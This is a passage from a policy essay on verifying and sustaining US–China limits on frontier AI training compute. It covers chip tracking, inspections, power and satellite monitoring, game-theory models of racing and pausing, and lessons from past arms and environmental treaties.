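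Gan's model supports Davidson's worry. If a pause limits only training, the time left to respond to cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, because chips keep accumulating. In Gan's main example, which uses illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. If both sides paused for two years while chips kept accumulating, the follower could close the same gap in under six months.

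Plan A proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, the United States could quickly seize the Chinese machines, so China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its machines in Mongolia before China could seize them. Neither government seems likely to put its most valuable computers where its rival could most easily take them.

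The two plans differ largely because Scher and colleagues think a short pause might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe, while the AI Futures Project thinks a long one would probably collapse, as the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia eventually did. The AI Futures Project wants to use the time before that happens.

### Ending or leaving an agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms control and environmental treaties for guidance on how a limit should end. None of the treaties set out conditions for ending the whole agreement, and most only explain how one country can leave.

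Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when AI development would be safe enough to resume. In extraordinary circumstances, countries could withdraw early with four months' notice. The fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building could leave before the outsider finished. The notice period would have to shrink if construction got faster.

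### How well each check works

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, concluded that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Some simpler checks are ready now.

| Check | What it detects | What a rival learns | Does it work today? |
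|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Gaps between a country's claims and other evidence | Where data centres are and how big they are | Yes |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Production and sales | Mostly for new chips, less well for old ones |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips in a known building | Equipment and layout, perhaps more | Yes, if governments admit inspectors |
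| Satellites and electricity records | Large hidden data centres | Little from satellites, more from electricity records | Down to about 10,000 H100s |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their approved place | Roughly where each chip is | Probably feasible, but not in general use |
| Checks on the computation | Banned training on known chips | Almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the design | Only in research |
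| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

### Declarations, chip tracking and inspections

Each country would first list its data centres, their owners and the chips inside. About 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about Plan A. The list would give inspectors specific claims to check, though it would not be proof by itself. Any undeclared data centre would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

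Inspectors would compare these lists with records of chips. Manufacturers would log each new chip when it left the factory, and inspectors would follow it through testing and packaging to its data centre. They would need access to SMIC as well as TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could currently hide a factory that makes leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Using public sources, Epoch AI has identified the owners of about 78% of the world's AI chips, but it has confirmed which buildings they are in for only about 15%. Governments could do much better with customs and sales records, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they worked together.

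Inspectors visiting a declared site could count chips, compare serial numbers, examine the cabling and install cameras with seals that show tampering. Visits would have to come at short notice, or the owner could move equipment out first. A visit might also reveal military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive sites now, so that they can admit inspectors later.

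### Satellites, electricity and location checks

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling units that look unusually large for its floor area of about 2,000 square metres. A building with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

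Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a single test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but none of the sites in the test were deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

Electricity records can help inspectors find the larger sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But a government could generate that much power off the grid, and a large, steady load might also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, so inspectors would still need to confirm what a site contains.

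Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip, which returns a reply that only that chip could have produced. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because networks often cause delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several servers can narrow down the chip's position.

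*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add tracking to many existing chips with a firmware update. Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman that the company could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirement "potentially infeasible".

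The act is a weak model for a treaty, though, because it covers only exported American chips, while a treaty would also have to cover Huawei's chips and the millions of Nvidia chips in the United States. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March also lets officials choose periodic audits instead of location checks and gives them up to a year to impose either. Owners could also refuse the firmware update, so inspectors would still need to know which chips should be responding to location checks.

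### What is the cluster computing?

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit made an early detailed proposal for checking training runs. Chips would log traces of their activity, and developers would declare their training runs. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory to keep developers from training on chips outside the system.

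Rerunning the work could expose a developer's code, data and model. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this:

1. While the cluster runs, a trusted device computes a short code from the data passing through it. The code is like a fingerprint. It doesn't reveal the data, but it changes if anyone later alters them.
2. The developer sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
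3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, rerun samples of the work and test whether it followed the rules.
4. The rival government learns only whether the developer passed.

The main difficulty is finding a device that both countries trust to produce the fingerprints. Some AI chips already have security features that could do it. But nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese officials could not be sure that Nvidia's chips had no back door, and American officials would have the same doubt about Huawei's. Separate devices on the network cables are more promising, because the two countries could make them together in an older, simpler factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* contains a design for such a device, but not a finished product. Harack and colleagues think these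 devices might take only months to develop and install, but add that many questions about cost and difficulty remain.

A power meter is a much simpler check, but it reveals less. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Running a model for many users doesn't produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

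Each of those tests used five minutes of readings. A day contains 288 such periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site. Inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods, which Kimpson and colleagues also tried. Other machines with a similar rhythm could still trigger the alarm. The method also needs testing in a real data centre.

But the field is moving quickly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection. Kimpson and colleagues published one that October in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200, although a single chip is far simpler to monitor than a building full of them.

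*Introducing Plan A* predicts that the monitoring technology for its data centres could be ready in one to two years. According to the interview summary, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. American companies alone are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

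### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff among six largely independent ways to check an agreement. The other three use security features in chips, devices on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The methods that rely on people need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers have solved several open problems.

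It is hard to say how well reports from staff would work as a check. A government could choose loyal staff for a secret military project, and anyone who reported it to foreign inspectors might be prosecuted for espionage in either country. The agreement would have to make such reports legal, give staff a confidential way to contact inspectors, and protect their families. Both governments would also worry that staff might reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

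The methods are most useful together. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all three only one time in eight. Satellites and whistleblowers are nearly independent because they fail for different reasons. Combining satellites with aerial photographs adds less, since a roof can hide the same activity from both.

### How long would a hidden stock need?

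Suppose a country signs an agreement but keeps some chips hidden. If they run at 40% of their peak speed, then:

seconds needed = operations in the run ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 0.4 × 10^15)

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
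| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 660,000 | 860 megawatts | 1 hour | 44 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Those chips have many owners, and running them all in one place would take about five times the power available to the computers at Huawei's Horinger data centre.

With a limit of 10^27 operations, inspectors would mainly have to find sites with around 100,000 H100s. Satellites can usually see buildings that size, unless someone has carefully disguised them. With MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, a country could break the rule in a month with 1,000 H100s in a building that looks like a hospital. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. But inspectors would then have to find far smaller sites, which current methods can't do reliably.

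By the same calculation, the limit on cluster size in *A Narrow Path* keeps runs well below its limit on total operations. If the largest legal cluster is 10,000 H100s, a nine-month run reaches only about 10^26 operations, a tenth of the official maximum. In *Keep the Future Human*, the limits on cluster size and total operations match, since 100,000 H100s reach 10^27 operations in about nine and a half months.

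A run of several years makes no sense in an open race, but a secret project during a worldwide pause would face fewer competitors and could take that long.

Plan A estimates that China could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the agreement began. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by 2029, so the hidden stock would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Even the smaller stock could perform 10^27 operations in under five months. Plan A still forecasts that a secret project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because it would have so few chips for research. That forecast depends heavily on how few new algorithms leak to the project.

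### What wears a limit down

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^27 operations would take about 4 × 10^25 after three years, and 10,000 hidden H100s could train it in three and a half months instead of eight years. If the number fell tenfold a year, as the Institute for Progress thinks it may, the same chips could train the model in three days after three years of progress. An agreement that also limited large experiments would probably slow this progress, but a single discovery can bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

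*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if an agreement limited only computing power, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms. The agreement could lower its limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites, and eventually the limit would reach ordinary computers. The alternative is to restrict research as well. Ideas don't produce heat that inspectors could detect, so they would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The main thing in their favor is that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

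Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many sites. The chips in a large run exchange so much data that they normally have to be close together. If that changed, a country could divide 100,000 H100s among a hundred buildings, each too small for satellites to recognise. To test their methods against a pessimistic case, Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of speed. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find them.

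A limit on training also doesn't cover what a model gains during inference. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have built models that reason at length before answering, and these often do better on hard problems with more time. A model that reasons ten times as long uses about ten times the computing power, but none of it counts towards the limit on training. A company can also run thousands of copies at once and have them check one another's work. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, an agreement would have to control inference too. Inspectors would then have to examine companies' and governments' everyday use of AI, which both countries would find much harder to accept than a count of their chips.

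## Would both countries keep to a limit?

The United States and China would probably keep to a limit on computing power only if both governments thought the race endangered them and each could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Neither condition holds today. Trump describes coming second as the main danger, and inspectors can't yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing. Formal models help show what would have to change, although most of their numbers are assumptions.

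### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by holding back, as long as its rival does too. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them could catch a hare alone.

The game the two countries are in depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Gan calculates a country's payoff by multiplying the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the value of what the country would then have, and subtracting the cost of racing or waiting. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if they make the same choice. Racing costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2. If both wait, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one races alone, the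 chance is 20%, and the country that races gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

The first row of this table is Gan's example. The other rows apply the same formula to higher risks.

| Believed risk if one races / if both race | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% / 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
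| 60% / 80% | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Restraint always pays |

With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when a country estimates the risk of racing alone at more than 34%. Holding back still requires trust in a stag hunt. In the middle row, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for this reason.

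Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Washington believed the first row and Beijing the second, Washington would race. Beijing would then race too, because 0.7 is more than 0.4.

Some company leaders already talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

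Two studies for the think tank RAND also link danger to cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that the dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, according to Tan's summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

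### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, works out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In its model, two countries each choose either to race or to pause and make their AI completely safe. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries.

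The paper measures the harm from that outcome as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Its formulas give the thresholds below if the loser gets nothing and neither country is very uncertain about what superintelligence requires.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning if both choose alike | At any cost | Cost above 1.4 |
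| That leader's follower | Cost above 3.6 | Cost above 16.4 |

Two equal rivals are therefore in a stag hunt if they think a catastrophe would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. When one is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause. If a catastrophe would be 3 times as bad as winning would be good, a strong leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it.

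The thresholds for pausing are lower when losing is less bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, equal rivals pause together once the cost reaches only 0.8, and pause alone once it reaches 5.9. Restraint may be easier for Beijing than for Washington, even though China is behind, because Beijing seems content to have models a few months behind the best.

The paper's weakest argument is that governments increasingly see the danger, so a moratorium may be closer than most people think. It cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and polls that cover only Americans. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone who expects a loss of control to mean human extinction would presumably put the cost far above 16.4, which makes pausing alone the best choice in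 the model, but neither government behaves as if it expects extinction.

### When fear of coming second decides

Tan concludes nearly the opposite, that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to whether rivals race. In Tan's model, two countries are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. If that country's AI is unsafe, both suffer the same damage.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each country 100, and deployment costs 1. The payoffs are:

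- leader = 0.8 × value of the AI − 0.2 × 100 − 1
- follower = −0.2 × 100

The expected damage of 20 appears in both lines and cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better than following if the AI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is worth the risk only if the AI is worth more than 26.25. Between those values, each country deploys an AI that it expects to leave it worse off, because it would be even worse off if its rival deployed first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the damage were 1,000, the range would run from 1.25 to about 251.

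A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose an AI disaster would do 100 units of damage. If the country believes its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, it can expect going first to prevent 10 units of damage. This incentive grows with the size of the possible disaster, so the people most worried about careless Chinese developers may be the most eager to beat them.

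The damage cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys at once with the same risk, so waiting protects nobody. In the earlier models, both countries can wait, and restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan's model therefore fits the last weeks of a race better than a negotiation years earlier. Tan makes a similar distinction, noting that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race has begun.

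In Tan's model, inspections would help early on, because a country that knows its rival is far from AGI can take its time. Near the end they could do harm, because a country that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan suggests that the winner promise to share the benefits. In the example above, the leader would wait as long as is best for the two countries combined only if the follower got about 49% of the benefits. A limit on computing power would not by itself give the losing country a share, so the pressure to rush would remain.

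### Low risk, high risk and hidden models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists as *Racing to Ruin*, considers a wider range of risks. In its model, two companies can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Suppose that racing raises a company's profits by 10% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 6%, and safety research advances at half a racing company's speed. The model then has two limits:

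- lower limit = (1 − 0.5) × (10% − 6%) = 2% a year
- upper limit = (1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year

If the yearly chance of disaster is below 2%, neither company will keep to a safe pace, because each earns more by racing whatever its rival does. Between 2% and 5%, either racing or a safe pace can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above 5%, constant racing can't last, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

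Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research moved at 80% of a racing company's speed, the limits would fall to 0.8% and 2%. Restraint also has to start in time. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the companies do better by continuing to race than by waiting for the research to catch up.

Hidden models make restraint harder when the risk is between the two limits. A company that sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model can't respond until the rival has built up a lead. In the example, with a discount rate of 10% and a risk of 2.1% a year, a safe pace breaks down if companies can hide progress for more than about five months. At a risk of 3%, they would have to hide it for almost five years. Secrecy matters most when the danger is just high enough to justify restraint. Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as OpenAI now allows,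 could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two competing companies, neither of which can start again once it stops. If each is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped if they could see each other clearly. The paper also considers companies that each suspect their rival will never stop, whatever the danger. When that suspicion is strong enough, they always race to disaster.

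Better detection can at first make a limit harder to keep, though it can help later. Each company would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection shortens the wait for confirmation. An agreement could reduce this problem by having both countries stop on the same day, with inspectors already in place.

### How long would an agreement last?

Gan asks how long two countries would keep to a pause if they could cheat. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It takes that long because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

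If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the relation is:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. When u is 3.9, copying accounts for about four-fifths of the follower's progress and the ratio is 2. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan inferred the amount of copying from the AI Futures Project's figures of six and 12 months. With a lead of eight months and the same catch-up time, copying would account for only 58% of the follower's progress.

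As chip stocks grow during a joint pause, a follower that cheated could catch up faster, which leaves the leader less warning time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

The first row of the payoff table shows why a country would be tempted to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. Getting caught in time is worth 1.0, the same as an open race, because the leader then races too. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. The less time inspectors have to catch a cheater, the harder they must search to keep the chance that high, and both countries must pay for the extra searching. They will do so only as long as the agreement is still worth more to them than an open race.

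| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date a long way:

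| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never pays |

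The model stops applying after month 31.8, because a country that cheats after that no longer has time to catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. Cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily fail at month 31.8. Plan A proposes a longer pause, of five years.

Gan assigned values to survival and control without evidence, and the cost of monitoring is just as hypothetical, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful. For example, a pause that also stopped chip stocks from growing would keep the warning time from shrinking. A large American advantage in chips would make cheating easier to respond to, though it might make China less willing to sign.

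Greater danger does not always help the two countries keep to a limit. Gan also tests the AI Futures Project's much higher risk estimates, under which an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough that the leader's threat to join it is believable, and cooperation is worthwhile until month 10.4.

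The model makes cooperation look easier in other ways too. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, unlike the power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. A 32% chance of detection may leave a cheater worse off on average, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time, which few defence ministries would be comfortable with. Even with perfect incentives, both countries could keep racing because each expected the other to.

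Gan assumes that a follower that overtakes the paused leader has won something decisive, which makes cooperation look harder. But in the same example, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only that final goal mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

### When one country restrains itself alone

Restraint by the leader alone can raise the risk to the world, depending on when it slows down. Gan compares several policies while the follower races at full speed:

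| Policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the other country's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| The leader does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and work on safety | 7% | 79% |

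If we ignore the follower, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same stage after doing less safety research. An early pause works much better because the leader builds up safety knowledge before that stage.

The middle column assumes that the leader, once it finishes, can end the danger from the follower's AI, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. Nearly all the benefit of pausing alone depends on that assumption. If it is wrong, pausing alone lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

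Gan worked out a common rule for three American developers. If the model also includes a foreign follower, that follower would overtake them under the rule after about 13.6 months.

### What made past agreements last

Governments have rarely agreed to limit their weapons. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security, as Gan notes. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Inspectors who learned where China kept its chips would also know which sites to bomb. Gan's model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, so it leaves out this security risk.

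The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) avoided the problem by limiting things that satellites could already see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Neither had to let inspectors in. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by then, so a freeze would no longer leave it permanently behind. It kept more launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers.

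But satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union put several on each one, and their warhead totals grew by thousands. A limit on chips could similarly push developers towards better algorithms, which are even harder to count.

Slow construction also helped. A companion treaty restricted missile defences, and the Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American intelligence discovered the radar in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States had years to decide what to do, whereas the leader in Gan's example has months.

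Other agreements failed because one side resented being held to a lower limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, which many Japanese officers considered humiliating. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and left two years later. A freeze on today's chip stocks would leave China with about one-seventh as much computing power as the United States.

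Countries had much better incentives to keep to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone, as in the last row of the first payoff table. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 rich members agreed to help poorer ones pay to switch, and China joined the next year.

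Some producers still cheated. Emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, and scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They first reported the rise in 2018, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The delay of about five years did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly, but a secret AI project could overtake a paused rival in a fraction of that time.

An AI agreement could copy the protocol's rewards more easily than its slow timetable. The obvious reward for China would be access to American chips in return for inspections, but Beijing has already held back imports of Nvidia's H200. Washington would probably have to offer something that doesn't leave China dependent on American suppliers.
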